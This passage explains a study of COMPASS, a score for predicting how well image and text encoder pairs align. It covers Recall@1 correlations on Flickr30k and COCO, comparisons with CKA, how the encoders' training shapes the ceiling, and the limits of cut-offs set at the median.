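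CSA, the weighted CCA method, was then fitted to 72 pairs drawn from 19 image encoders and 10 text encoders, using captioned COCO photographs. COMPASS correlated with image-to-text Recall@1 at 0.90 on Flickr30k and 0.91 on COCO. Ease alone and ceiling alone each had correlations between 0.83 and 0.85, and CKA had correlations of 0.63 and 0.68. Splitting ease and ceiling at their medians produced four groups.

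| Ease | Ceiling | Pairs | Average Recall@1, Flickr30k | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | 28 | 46% | Align now |
| High | Low | 8 | 34% | Switch to an encoder with a different type of training |
| Low | High | 10 | 30% | Use more data, more training or a stronger partner |
| Low | Low | 26 | 21% | Give the pair low priority |

A test with longer training supports the idea of a ceiling. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić trained layers to connect six image encoders to one language model. With a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, Recall@1 rose from 14% after 10 rounds of training to 22% after 100, then stopped improving. With a CLIP image encoder, it rose from 42% to 59% and was still rising slightly at 300 rounds.

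Much of the ceiling's predictive power reflects how the image encoder was trained, which a user would already know. CLIP and SigLIP image encoders, which were trained on captions, have the highest ceilings, 0.13 to 0.14, and masked autoencoders have the lowest, 0.06. Ease adds information within a family of image encoders, where its median rank correlation with Recall@1 was 0.80, but it was only 0.43 among encoders trained to classify photographs. When the researchers replaced CSA with trained layers on 24 of the pairs, the ceiling alone predicted the results slightly better than the full score did.

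Despite CKA's poor showing, both it and COMPASS ranked the best Flickr30k pair first, so either would have worked for choosing a single good pair. CKA's top five pairs averaged 59%, against 58% for COMPASS's, and COMPASS did better only further down the list. The study also corrected its scores by shuffling and searched over layers, so the problem that Shi and colleagues describe may have weakened CKA's results.

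Each score applies to one way of reading vectors out of an encoder, including the choice of layer and how the word vectors are combined. Averaging the word vectors of SigLIP's text encoder gave overlaps of 0.02 to 0.03 with every image encoder, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for the other text models. Pairs using these averaged vectors also retrieved worse after alignment, at 21% on average, but Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić warn that the result applies to that readout and not to SigLIP in general.

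COMPASS cannot establish whether an alignment is worth attempting, because its cut-offs are medians. About half the encoder pairs in any library count as high on each number, even if every pair is useless. It is most useful for narrowing a long list, since scoring all 190 encoder pairs took about 21 minutes, compared with an estimated 86 to 102 hours to align them all. Once only a few candidates remain, a more direct test is to fit a ridge or CCA map on part of the pilot data and measure Recall@1 on the held-out pilot pairs. Adding unpaired items as extra wrong candidates makes the search realistically hard.
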